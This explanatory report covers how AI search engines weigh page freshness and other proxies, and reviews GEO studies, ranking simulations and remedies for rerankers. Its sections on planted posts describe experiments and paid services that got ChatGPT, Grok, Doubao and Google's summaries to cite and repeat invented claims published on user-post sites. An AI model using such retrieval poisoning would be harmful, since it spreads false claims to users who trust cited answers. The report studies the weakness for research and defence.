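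Missing dates are a problem within websites too. Chen and Koudas downloaded the pages after the 90 days and discarded any date later than the middle of a page's citations. If a publisher had updated a page in the meantime and only the new date was shown, the page counted as undated. The pages that publishers refresh most often were therefore the most likely to be left out of the estimate for age.

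### Simpson's paradox

Advice on winning citations from AI engines often includes adding a block of frequently asked questions (FAQs). Chen and Koudas found that pages with an FAQ block had 18.1 percent more citations than pages without one across all websites. Compared with other pages on the same website, they had 3.4 percent fewer, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern across a whole population disappears or reverses within each of its groups.

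Suppose a famous website and an obscure one have 100 pages each. The famous one uses FAQ blocks on most of its pages:

| Website | Pages with FAQ | Average citations | Pages without FAQ | Average citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 80 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Obscure | 20 | 4 | 80 | 5 |
| Both together | 100 | 16 | 100 | 8 |

On each website, pages with an FAQ block have one fewer citation than pages without one. Across both websites, however, pages with the block average $(80 \times 19 + 20 \times 4)/100 = 16$ citations, compared with $(20 \times 20 + 80 \times 5)/100 = 8$ for the others. FAQ blocks seem to double citations because most of them are on the famous website.

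The real data had a milder version of this imbalance. FAQ blocks appeared on 43 percent of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and 23 percent in the least-cited quarter. Structured data was associated with 7.5 percent more citations when pages were compared across websites, but 5.3 percent fewer when they were compared within the same website. The associations for author information and faster loading reversed in the same way. The effect of summary boxes stayed positive but fell from 20.9 to 6.9 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Moore and Dunne found that the apparent benefits of FAQ blocks and structured data also shrank or reversed when they compared pages on the same website.

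Update dates could produce the same illusion. If "FAQ" in the table were replaced by "updated in the last three months", recent pages would seem to earn twice as many citations because the famous website's editors keep most of its pages current. A company can't rule this out by comparing cited pages from different websites, no matter how many citations it collects.

Comparing pages within a website can't detect a benefit that all the pages share. If FAQ blocks on some pages made an engine more likely to cite the whole website, the pages without them would benefit too. There is also little to compare when a company builds all its pages from the same template. This may be why no feature passed all five tests on the internet providers' own websites.

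### How much retrieval explains

Matching the questions is the clearest advantage a page can have in these data, but it doesn't explain most of the differences between pages. For ChatGPT, all fourteen features together explained only 2.8 percent of the variation in citations between pages of the same website.

Chen and Koudas looked for other factors in the searches they had recorded from ChatGPT's model, which cover 13 runs of the home internet questions. For each page, they counted how often the search retrieved it and how often it ranked in the top five. These two counts explained 32 percent of the variation in citations (95 percent interval, 24 to 42 percent). When they shuffled the counts among pages of the same website, the share fell to 0.05 percent, so the method itself did not produce the result.

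A strong link was almost inevitable, since ChatGPT's model cited only pages that its searches had returned. The 32 percent also isn't evidence against an effect of freshness. If the search boosts new pages, it retrieves them more often, and the 32 percent already includes that effect.

The 2.8 percent is more informative about dates because that analysis did not hold retrieval constant, so it includes any effect that a page's age had through search retrieval. Among pages that ChatGPT cited, age therefore explains very little about which ones it cited most, as far as the researchers could measure it.

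However, the sample contains only pages with at least two citations. If a time filter removed every page more than a year old, those pages would never enter the analysis, and age could seem unimportant among the rest. Chen and Koudas also compared 4,513 cited pages with 5,262 uncited pages from the internet providers' websites, and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in paragraph match multiplied the odds of citation by 11.9. They don't report the same comparison for age, though it would better test whether older pages are missing from the results.

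Chance doesn't explain most of the unexplained variation, because citation counts from odd and even days had a correlation of 0.82. But the engines' choices changed over longer periods. For ChatGPT, two-week periods shared 40 percent of the variation within websites when they were two weeks apart, but only 14 percent when they were ten weeks apart. A publisher who updates a page and gains citations a month later may therefore be seeing a change that would have happened anyway.

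In the smaller set of questions, retrieval explained 30 percent of the variation and page features 10 percent. With only 629 pages, that difference was not statistically significant.

### The effect of brand names

A model's existing knowledge of websites and companies can also influence its answers. Chen and Koudas tested this without web search, controlling everything the model read. They gave ChatGPT's and Gemini's models a real question and descriptions of five products to rank. The descriptions were similar in length, and each came with an excerpt from another website. They then hid or revealed the brand and publisher names while keeping the stated facts the same.

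With ChatGPT's model, revealing brand names changed how often products reached the top three by 2.1 times as much as repeating an identical prompt did. With Gemini's model, it was 3.3 times as much. In ChatGPT's model, revealing the names lowered the cable company Spectrum's rate of reaching the top three by 33 percentage points and raised Google Fiber's by 12.

A model may have good reason to use a company's name, because it may know something relevant that the description leaves out, such as the fact that Spectrum mainly sells cable connections when the question is about fibre. The researchers therefore ran another version in which they assigned the names at random and told the models that the names carried no information. The models still used them. With five products and three top places, a product should reach the top three in 60 percent of answers on average. ChatGPT's model put the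 same description there in 80 percent of answers under one name and 39 percent under another. For Gemini's model, the gap between names was 18 percentage points.

Publisher names had much less effect, changing the rankings only 1.3 times as much as repetition did for ChatGPT's model and 1.6 times as much for Gemini's. This suggests that a well-known publisher gains little from its name once the model is reading the text. In the recorded searches, however, pages from websites that ChatGPT's model had recommended from memory had 1.6 times the odds of being cited compared with other pages at the same search rank. Those websites may also have had better pages, a possibility that only the experiment with hidden names ruled out.

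Chen and Koudas used only small models, GPT-5.4 nano for ChatGPT and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for Gemini, and accessed them through APIs instead of the consumer apps. Larger models may rely less on names, since collection dates almost never misled the strongest models of 2026. The questions were commercial, in English and about the US market, so the results on page age may not apply to history or basic science.

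## How publishers adapt their pages to the signal

AltaVista, a leading search engine before Google, launched in 1995 and seems to have ranked pages mainly by how well their words matched the query. To attract visitors, publishers repeated popular search terms (keyword stuffing), sometimes in text that only the search engine could see (hidden text). Because the companies kept their ranking formulas private, Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes (2024), in *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search*, infer how the early engines worked from these tactics. Word matching had been a reasonable guide to relevance until publishers started writing for it, so this is a clear case of adversarial Goodhart.

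Under BM25, with $k_1$ at 1.2 and page length ignored, a word that occurs 100 times scores only about 2.2 times as much as one that occurs once. But a publisher can still add search terms for subjects the page doesn't really cover.

In the late 1990s, Google began to rely heavily on links from other pages, which a publisher controls less easily than words. Its PageRank algorithm gives a page a score that depends on how many pages link to it and how important those pages are. In its usual form:

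$$PR(p) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{q \to p} \frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pages on the web, the sum covers every page $q$ that links to $p$, and $L(q)$ is the number of links on $q$. The constant $d$ is typically 0.85. If we multiply the scores by $N$, the average page scores 1 and a page with no incoming links scores 0.15. A link from a page that scores 200 and has 50 links adds $0.85 \times 200/50 = 3.4$. A link from a page that nobody links to adds at most $0.85 \times 0.15 \approx 0.13$, so it takes about 27 such pages to match the first link.

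Faking a page's importance with links takes more work than repeating a word, but not much more once software can generate the pages. Publishers traded links, bought them, and built groups of websites that existed only to link to one another. Google treats these link schemes as spam, but a crawler can't always distinguish a paid link from an honest one.

Deepak P and colleagues draw on advice to choose a proxy that is simple and hard to optimise, because it can't be kept secret for long from many clever publishers. By that standard, a page's date is a poor proxy, since the publisher controls it completely and can change it in seconds.

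### Dates that change when the page doesn't

A recent change to a page is weak evidence of new information, even when the publisher has no intent to mislead. Fetterly, Manasse and colleagues (2003), in *A Large-Scale Study of the Evolution of Web Pages*, downloaded 151 million pages once a week for eleven weeks. When a page changed, usually only its markup (the code that controls layout) was different or the change was otherwise trivial. That proportion may have changed since, but a site can still alter thousands of pages at once by replacing a menu.

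Some publishers go further and change a page's date without substantially changing its content. Google's advice to website owners, *Creating helpful, reliable, people-first content*, lists this as a warning sign that a page was made for search engines. It also warns against adding or removing a lot of material just to make a site seem fresh, and says that this won't improve rankings. These warnings suggest that such practices are common enough to concern Google, but they don't show how common they are or how reliably Google detects them.

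If publishers change the dates on pages they haven't revised, a recent date becomes a weaker sign of revision. Suppose 100 pages cover a subject, and editors have revised 30 of them in the past month. If only those 30 have a recent date, a recent date always identifies a revised page. If publishers also change the dates on half of the other pages, 65 pages look recent and only 46 percent of those are revised. If they change the dates on all the other pages, the figure is 30 percent, no better than picking a page at random. Each publisher also has more reason to change the date once competitors have, because a page with an accurate older date then looks neglected.

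A publisher can also try to look fresh by deleting old pages. In August 2023, Gizmodo reported that the technology site CNET had removed thousands of old articles. According to an internal memo, removing them would signal to Google that CNET was fresh and deserved to rank above its competitors. Google's search liaison account replied publicly that Google has nothing against old content and that it can still be helpful. If that reply is accurate, CNET removed part of its archive for a ranking benefit that didn't exist. Publishers act on what they believe a search engine favours, so a rumoured signal can change the web even if the engine doesn't use it.

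Figures about AI search now give publishers another reason to update pages. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* reports an Ahrefs test in which ChatGPT cited more than 1,000 blog posts, nearly 80 percent of them updated that year. BGR calls recency the greatest factor in being cited, but this figure, like Seer Interactive's, lacks a baseline. Publishers' own updates may even partly explain it. If most publishers of "best of" lists update them every year because they expect it to help, most cited lists will be recent whatever the engine prefers.

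### Rewriting pages for AI answers

Generative engine optimization, or GEO, means editing pages so that AI search engines cite or recommend them more often. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and tested nine kinds of edit. For each query, the researchers took the top five results from Google, picked one page at random and had a language model rewrite it, for example by adding statistics, quotations or references, or making the tone more authoritative. GPT-3.5 then wrote answers from the five pages, and the researchers measured how prominent the edited page had become in those answers.

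One of their measures counts the words in the sentences that cite a page and gives more weight to early sentences:

$$\text{visibility}(c) = \frac{\sum_{s \in S_c} |s|\, e^{-\text{pos}(s)/n}}{\sum_{s} |s|}$$

Here $S_c$ is the set of sentences that cite page $c$, $|s|$ is the length of sentence $s$ in words, and $\text{pos}(s)$ is its position among the answer's $n$ sentences. The denominator sums over all sentences in the answer.

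Aggarwal and colleagues reported gains of up to 40 percent, with references, quotations and statistics among the most effective additions. On Perplexity, they found gains of up to 37 percent. These gains are relative, and a fairly small change in an answer can produce gains this large. If an answer has five sentences of equal length and only the fourth cites the page, moving that sentence to second place multiplies the page's score by $e^{2/5} \approx 1.49$, a 49 percent gain.

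The 40 percent figure became a popular claim about GEO in general. Martinez rejects that general claim because 40 percent is the maximum on one measure in one configuration. He also has low confidence that honest GEO edits durably make a page easier to find across several engines.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested many of the same edits on a wider range of material, with more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents in six domains: retail products, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates. It measured rank gain, the number of places earlier that a model cites a document after the edit. Most of the edits produced gains close to zero. Moving a document up the list that the model reads helped much more.

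That last result may depend on the model, since Selvam and Ghosh found at most a modest effect of position with GPT-5.4. Puerto and colleagues also used a one-sided statistical test, which can detect an improvement but not harm, so an edit that failed the test may have had no effect or made the ranking worse.

The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, partly because they measure visibility differently. Suppose an answer cites a page third, and an edit to the page increases the citing text from one sentence to two without changing that position. The page's visibility roughly doubles by word count but doesn't change by rank. One study also highlighted its best results, while the other emphasised what most edits did across six domains. An edit can work for some questions and still achieve little on average.

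Competition also matters. Aggarwal and colleagues edited one page and left its four rivals alone. Puerto and colleagues varied how many documents received the same edit, and found that the average gain shrank as more of them did. Some of this is simple arithmetic. Suppose an answer cites all of $n$ documents and an edit is so effective that every edited document moves ahead of every unedited one. If $k$ randomly chosen documents receive the edit, their average gain is:

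$$\frac{n+1}{2} - \frac{k+1}{2} = \frac{n-k}{2}$$

The average gain is two places when one of five documents makes the edit, one place when three do, and zero when all five do. Publishers may still feel they have to make the edit, since anyone who doesn't will fall behind those who do.

Both experiments start with pages that the engine has already retrieved. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, point out that most academic work does the same, while companies that sell GEO have to get pages retrieved first. The companies do this partly by publishing on other websites that AI engines already cite, and they track the results on live engines. According to Martinez, an edit that helps a page when the engine writes its answer can make the page harder to retrieve. Newer test beds such as SAGEO Arena cover more of the process, and *Do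 GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how AI engines rank rewritten product pages once they are published on the live web.

### Twenty rounds of rewriting

A single edit can't show what happens when publishers keep adapting to one another's success. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated this for 20 rounds. They used documents from C-SEO Bench, with 20 queries in each of the six domains and 5 to 10 documents per query. The simulation works as follows:

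1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents for each query five times, in shuffled order, and the average becomes the ranking.
2. A program measures 25 features of each document, such as its length, headings, quotations and mentions of years. It labels the top 10 percent of documents as winners, finds the five features that best distinguish them from the rest, and sets the winners' average values as the target.
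3. GPT-5.4-mini rewrites about 29 percent of the losing documents, chosen at random, to bring them closer to the target. Its instructions are to preserve the facts and keep roughly the same length. The winners stay as they are.
4. The next round starts with the new set of documents. At the start and after every fifth round, Claude Haiku 4.5 rates each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness, and the average is its quality score.

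The simulation moves the losing documents towards the target by design, so that movement isn't a finding. The researchers tested whether closeness to the winning profile remained a sign of quality, using Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of documents on two scales. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

| Domain | Correlation at start | Correlation after 20 rounds | Change | Quality at start | Quality after 20 rounds |
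|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | −0.047 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | −0.067 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | −0.018 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web questions | 0.202 | 0.095 | −0.107 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | −0.104 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debates | 0.104 | 0.039 | −0.065 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation between closeness to the profile and the quality order fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average, but it was weak from the start. Even in the domain with the highest starting value, 0.202, closeness accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in the quality order. Every correlation was still positive at the end, though the one for books was practically zero.

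Page quality rose for retail products and hardly changed for news and debates. It fell at every check for books and video games, and books lost 0.18 points in total. The simulation therefore doesn't show that repeated optimisation makes pages worse in general, although it may have done so in some domains.

To test whether rewriting alone could weaken the correlation, the researchers repeated the simulation in three domains with randomly chosen targets. The correlation rose by 0.001 for retail and 0.014 for debates, and fell by 0.036 for news. All three results are better than those in the main simulation, which suggests that targeting the winners' features weakened the correlation more than rewriting itself did.

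The changes are small compared with the differences between runs, though. For debates, the correlation before any rewriting was 0.104 in the main simulation and 0.009 in the one with random targets, a larger gap than the fall of 0.065 that the comparison is meant to explain. The correlation also changed unevenly over the rounds. For news, it was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start, so a simulation that stopped there would have shown a rise.

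The agreement between domains is more convincing than any single result. If rises and falls were equally likely, all six domains would fall only once in 64 times. The correlation stayed positive in the main debates simulation, but it ended at −0.049 in a variation that gave every losing document the same fixed chance of a rewrite.

In all six domains, the winners also became easier to identify from their surface features. For retail, the probability that the program rated a random winner above a random loser rose from 0.805 to 0.877. With only 10 to 20 winners per domain and 25 features to choose from, some of that separation could be due to chance. Surface features also became a poorer guide to quality.

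Freshness played a small part in the simulation. For web questions and debates, mentions of years were among the three strongest features at the start, but not after 10 or 20 rounds. The published list gives only the strength of each feature, so it doesn't show whether mentioning more years helped or hurt. When a document needed more mentions of years, the rewriting model was instructed to include recent ones "to signal freshness" without inventing facts, which is much like changing the date on an old page.

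Several checks support the simulation's other parts. When the ranking model wrote answers from the same documents, a cited document had ranked above an uncited one about 85 percent of the time, so the ranking is a reasonable stand-in for visibility. Three people rated 60 of the documents, and their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.58. Another model checked 3,472 rewrites and found invented material in 3.4 percent, too little to easily explain the main pattern. However, the simulated publishers get a much clearer signal than real ones do, and the ranker never changes. Commercial search companies can retrain their rankers or add signals when publishers exploit the old ones.

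### Planted posts on the live web

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University published new pages and waited to see whether real AI search tools would cite them. In March 2026, they also sent 120 questions to ten tools and recorded which websites the tools cited. Of each tool's ten most-cited sites, six to ten allowed ordinary users to post.

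In April, the team published 27 articles on nine such sites, covering three subjects. According to Search Engine Journal, these were an invented concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and an invented keyboard. Each article included made-up names or numbers that the team could recognise in the tools' answers. Before publishing, the team checked that the tools knew nothing of the inventions. For a week afterwards, they asked every tool five questions a day on each subject.

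| Subject | Tools that cited a post, out of ten | Answers citing a post | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion question | 3 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages exclude tools that never cited a post on that subject, and count the others only from the day they first cited one. Across all tools, subjects and days, 176 of 1,004 answers cited a post.

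Differences in freshness can't explain the gap between the subjects, because all the articles were new. Nothing else on the web described the made-up concept, so even an engine that favored old pages would have had only the new posts to cite. People had already written a great deal about AI and programmers' jobs. The keyboard was also made up, but pages about real keyboards can give a good answer to someone who asks which one to buy. The results fit the idea that new posts are most easily cited when no other page answers the question.

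They don't prove it, because people would also ask different kinds of questions about the three subjects, and the main experiment had only one subject of each type. A follow-up with ten other invented subjects makes a chance result less likely. For nine of them, at least one tool cited a post or repeated a planted detail, but the number of tools citing a post varied from zero to eight depending on the subject.

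A page about the Cactus Gravity Protocol really is the best match for a question about it, so citing that page isn't necessarily evidence of over-reliance on freshness or any other proxy. The danger is an answer that presents the claim as established when it rests on a single unverified source. Planted details appeared in 53 percent of Grok's answers about the concept after its first citation. Perplexity cited the posts in 37 percent of its answers, but none of its answers contained planted details.

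Another experiment kept timing equal and changed the website. For each of five obscure places, Liu and colleagues wrote two articles with matching structure and length. They put one on a site that the tools often cited and the other on a site that the tools rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site produced the first citation or planted detail in all five pairs. Among the rarely or never cited sites, the best result took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog received no citation within a week. A recent date was not enough, and the choice of site probably mattered a great deal, although the articles in each pair also took different positions.

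The Fudan experiments didn't isolate the effect of freshness. That would require publishing the same article with an old date and a new one, on comparable sites, about a subject that other pages already cover well. The experiments did find that citations can outlast the pages they point to. The team deleted all 27 articles after 11 days, and Doubao still cited the deleted posts about the invented concept on each of the next four days.

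Companies already sell this kind of placement. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers offering GEO or closely related services, and those aimed at English-speaking markets advertised entry prices from $29 to $2,500 a month. The team paid one Chinese vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts within half an hour, and within another hour Doubao had cited one of them and repeated its planted details. This was one purchase tested on one tool, so it shows that the service can work but not how often.

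### Invented facts that spread between sites

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, ran a simpler test in 2026. He published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs, with himself in first place. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours, he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat it, according to Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026).

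As with the Fudan concept, there was hardly any competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's data showed a flat line for searches on the subject. Google told the BBC that results can be poorer for such "data voids", subjects on which the web has little reliable information, and that it was working to stop its AI summaries from appearing for them.

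Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest, and failed. Her article was newer than Germain's, so a strong preference for recent pages should have helped her. Germain attributes her failure to the support his claim already had from other pages, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim while saying it was false. One informal attempt can't show how much recency usually counts, but in this case an older claim supported by more pages beat a newer one.

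This repetition can happen without planning. Lily Ray, a search consultant, writes in Search Engine Journal that when she asked Perplexity for recent news about search, its answer described a September 2025 Google ranking update called "Perspectives" that never happened. Perplexity cited two marketing agencies' blogs, both apparently written by AI, and other sites carried the same story. Ray's theory is that one AI-written article invents a detail, automated sites looking for fresh material copy it, and an AI search engine then finds several pages that agree. The theory is plausible but untested, since she didn't trace who copied whom.

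If she is right, freshness and repetition reinforce each other. A site that publishes quickly to look current has little time to check a claim, and each copy adds another recent page that seems to confirm it. A second report strengthens the evidence only if it is independent of the first, and an engine that counts pages can't distinguish independent reports from copies unless it traces each page's source.

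Ray tested part of this in January 2026 by publishing a made-up story on her own blog about another Google update, which it said Google had approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Google's AI summary repeated the story within 24 hours, when no other site had reported it. ChatGPT repeated it too, but with a note that it didn't match Google's official announcements. Her blog is well known in the search industry and has many links from other sites, which may have helped, although Germain's little-visited site got a similar result. Ray deleted the article after other sites began to cover it and people saw it in their news feeds.

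On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in its search engine, according to Search Engine Journal. The Fudan tests were run earlier, so they can't show whether enforcement has made planted claims less likely to get through.

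## Methods for reducing reliance on a proxy

Before choosing a remedy, developers need to know whether the problem lies with publishers or with the ranker. Google's spam policy may deter publishers from planting false claims, but it doesn't correct a ranker that gives dates too much weight. Retraining the ranker won't stop publishers from changing their dates.

### A swap test for dates

The published swap tests for dates have gaps. Fang and colleagues compared only passages of equal relevance and did not describe a run in which both passages had the same date. Oh and colleagues used better controls but tested how models answer questions, not how models rank pages.

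A sounder test could use pairs of TREC passages in which human judges gave one passage a 3 and the other a 1, for questions with settled answers. The model would pick the more relevant passage under five conditions:

- **No dates.** This shows how often the model picks the better passage from the text alone.
- **The same date on both.** Here the date favours neither passage, so any change must come from the extra line or from chance.
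- **A newer date on the better passage.**
- **The same two dates, exchanged.** Both arrangements contain the same text and the same dates, so a consistent difference between them comes from which passage has the newer date.
- **Real dates.** On real pages, dates and content go together, so this condition shows whether the model's use of dates helps or hurts in practice.

Each pair should appear in both orders, because a model may be biased towards whichever passage comes first. Repeating one condition shows how many choices change by chance. Testing 1,000 pairs in both orders under the five conditions takes 10,000 model calls, not counting repeats. For a list of 100 pages, the experimenter would randomly shuffle the dates several times instead of swapping two.

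Oh and colleagues used two more controls worth copying. One replaced the date with a field describing how a page was fetched. The other gave each version of a page a collection date that matched the period it described, which raised scores on questions about the earlier period by 13.5 to 24.8 percentage points compared with leaving the collection date out. Without a control like the second, a model may seem unaffected by dates only because it didn't process them.

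The table shows how to read some possible results. Each percentage is an invented figure for the share of pairs in which the model picks the passage graded 3.

| No dates | Same date on both | Better passage newer | Better passage older | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | Dates have no effect |
| 90 | 80 | 80 | 80 | The extra line distracts the model, but the date in it has no effect |
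| 90 | 90 | 94 | 84 | A newer date counts a little |
| 90 | 90 | 99 | 45 | A newer date usually beats better content |
| 90 | 90 | 84 | 94 | The model slightly prefers older dates |

These results can also show how many grades of relevance a newer date is worth. Let $P$ be the probability of picking the better passage and $\Delta g$ the difference in grades. Let $\Delta t$ be 1 if the better passage is newer, −1 if it is older, and 0 if the dates are the same:

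$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a\,\Delta g + b\,\Delta t$$

When both have the same date, 90 percent gives $2a = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$, so each grade is worth 1.10. In the row with 45 percent, $2.20 - b = \ln(45/55) \approx -0.20$, so $b$ is 2.40 and a newer date is worth about 2.2 grades. In the row with 84 percent, a newer date is worth about half a grade. These values apply only to the date gap used in the experiment.

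Time-sensitive queries need a separate score, based on new grades from judges who can see the dates. A single average could hide two faults that cancel out, such as ignoring dates for news queries and relying on them too much for history queries.

### Hiding dates from the model

If the test shows that a model gives dates too much weight, the simplest remedy is to hide them. A program can remove pages whose dates don't fit the question, then pass the rest to the model without their date lines.

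Filtering of this kind can work very well when the dates are right. In tests by Oh and colleagues on invented records, five open models answered at least 93 percent of questions correctly when they were given only the newer version. The same models nearly always failed when they were given both versions with a misleading collection date.

A search system can filter pages by date and then hide the date line from the model. But if a page's date is wrong, the model can't correct the filter's mistake. The model can also still see any years mentioned in the text. And if two pages that disagree both pass the filter, the model can't use the hidden dates to choose between them.

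In *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026) tested how much language models gain from dates and other labels on the text they read. They started with ordinary passages and split them into separate facts in JSON, a structured data format, leaving the label fields blank. They then filled in the fields in stages: first the period when each fact was true, then confidence scores and notes on conflicting sources, and finally details of where the fact came from.

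The table separates the effect of splitting the text from the combined effect of all the labels. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Test | Ordinary passages | Change from splitting the text | Further change from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempLAMA (facts on a given date) | 0.717 | −0.008 | +0.204 |
| TimeQA (time questions about a paragraph) | 0.188 | −0.035 | −0.001 |
| MuSiQue (combining several facts) | 0.315 | −0.078 | +0.046 |
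| HotpotQA (comparing several facts) | 0.489 | −0.040 | −0.023 |
| SimpleQA (single facts) | 0.660 | −0.020 | +0.010 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.708 | +0.012 | −0.018 |

In the tests by Zerhoudi and colleagues, five of the six scores ended lower than with ordinary passages, but most of the larger losses came from splitting the text. The sixth score, on TempLAMA, ended 0.196 higher. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that adding more metadata lowers accuracy on every test. The initial runs used only 50 questions per condition, so changes of one or two hundredths may be noise.

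Dates produced the whole gain on TempLAMA, raising the score by 0.220 before the other labels lowered it slightly. That test mostly requires finding the fact whose period includes the date in the question. On TimeQA, where the model has to follow events through a paragraph, adding dates lowered the score by another 0.010. Even the TempLAMA gain probably overstates what publication dates can do, because a label such as "valid from 2012" shows directly when a fact was true, while a publication date is only indirect evidence.

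Adding a reliability label to counter a preference for new dates can give the model another proxy to overweight. Instructing GPT-4.1-mini to use the confidence scores raised the share of its answers that mentioned them from 14 to 70 percent, but lowered its TempLAMA score by 0.192. Asked which team Peyton Manning played for as of 2012, the model chose the Indianapolis Colts, a fact with a confidence of 0.9, over the Denver Broncos, which had a lower confidence but the right date.

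Choosing the labels separately for each question may work better. In a preliminary test, using a simple program to choose them scored 2.0 points higher than giving every question all the labels, and choosing them perfectly would have scored 6.5 points higher.

### Training rerankers to balance relevance and freshness

Developers can also train a reranker to use dates only where they help. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this, built from facts that had changed on Wikipedia, such as who coaches a football club. Each of its 7,316 queries comes with one passage that gives the current answer and 50 that don't. Some of the 50 are outdated, while others come from the current page but don't answer the question.

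An and colleagues tested 19 rerankers, all with access to the dates. Of the wrong passages that a reranker placed above the right one, 84 to 98 percent were outdated. An and colleagues interpret this as a strong bias toward older pages, the opposite of what Fang and colleagues found. But the percentage also depends on how many of the 50 wrong passages are outdated. If 90 percent are, a reranker that ignored dates would also get about 90 percent. The outdated share is probably high, because the outdated passages come from several old versions of each page and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while the others come from a single current version. The results show that rerankers often miss the current answer, but they are weak evidence of a preference for old pages.

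The researchers then compared ways to improve one reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-8B. They needed a second set of questions for which dates carried no information, so they took real Google searches from a collection called Natural Questions and put random dates on every query and passage. The scores are average precision, out of 100:

| Method | Facts that changed | Random dates |
|---|---|---|
| Original reranker | 62.4 | 60.9 |
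| Adding a date score (TempRALM) | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| Further training on both kinds of question | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Optimised instruction, best for changed facts | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| Optimised instruction, best for random dates | 68.9 | 62.3 |

TempRALM adds a date score to the meaning score, much like the additive freshness bonus described earlier. It gained 15 points where dates mattered and lost 21 where they didn't. Training on both kinds of question gained nearly as much without the loss. The random dates probably helped because they kept a new date from predicting a good answer on questions where dates didn't matter.

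A language model optimised the instructions over several rounds by examining the reranker's errors, criticising the current instruction and revising it. The optimised instructions produced a large gain, whereas the handwritten warnings about collection dates hardly helped models answer questions.

Both remedies could have taught or exploited a different shortcut. The questions about changed facts come from fixed templates, while the others are real searches. A reranker could learn to recognise the templates and use dates only for them. It would then score well in both columns but fail on new questions. Testing it on time-sensitive questions in people's own words would show whether that had happened.

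Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Re3*, built a reranker that learns how to weigh meaning against time:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha)\,\text{score}_{\text{meaning}} + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,\text{score}_{\text{time}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the learned value $\alpha$ into a weight between 0 and 1. One test uses weather forecasts, where the right passage is the latest forecast for the town and day in the question. Re3 ranked that passage first for 74.2 percent of queries, compared with 26.8 percent when the two scores had equal weight. In another test, with several versions of the same page, Re3 ranked the newest version first for 64.9 percent, compared with 36.4 percent.

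Cao and colleagues attribute Re3's advantage over equal weights to a balance that adapts to each query, but their formula contains a single $\alpha$ and doesn't show how the query changes it. The comparison shows that equal weights are a poor choice, but they would have to compare Re3 with the best fixed weight to show that the weights need to vary. Their tests also include no questions for which dates are irrelevant, so the results can't show whether Re3 avoids recency bias on settled subjects.

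Although Re3 was better at putting the newest version first, it had the right passage in its top five for 76.8 percent of queries in the test with several versions, compared with 85.3 percent for plain embedding similarity. An AI search engine that gives its model five passages might therefore do better with embedding similarity.

### Combining signals with different errors

Averaging several signals makes it less likely that the top page owes its place to an error, especially if the signals' errors are independent. In the earlier example of 100 pages, a single signal with an error of standard deviation 1 gave the chosen page an expected relevance of 1.77. If the engine averages $k$ such signals and the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$, the expected relevance becomes:

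$$\frac{2.51}{\sqrt{1+\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}}$$

If the signals' errors are independent, two signals raise it to 2.05 and four to 2.24, compared with 2.51 for perfect information. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four signals raise it only to 1.97, and adding more cannot raise it above the 2.05 that two independent signals achieve.

Search signals often share errors. A famous website may get more links, more clicks and more frequent updates than an obscure one with better answers, so adding these signals can count its fame three times. Inverse propensity weighting corrects clicks for a result's position on the page, but it doesn't remove the effect of fame.

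### Stopping early

Developers can also optimise the proxy less. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when to stop optimising in small artificial decision problems, such as crossing a grid. They measured the disagreement between the proxy and the true goal as an angle, $\theta$. At 0° the two rank every strategy the same way, and at 90° they are unrelated.

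Training at first moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When it reaches the limits of what is possible in the problem, it has to turn aside by some angle $\varphi$. The proxy then rises at only $\cos\varphi$ of its fastest rate, and the true goal may start to fall once $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90°. This leads to a simple rule, which is to stop when:

$$\frac{\text{proxy gain per unit of change}}{\text{fastest possible gain per unit of change}} < \sin\theta$$

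If the angle is 30°, training stops when the proxy rises at less than half its fastest rate.

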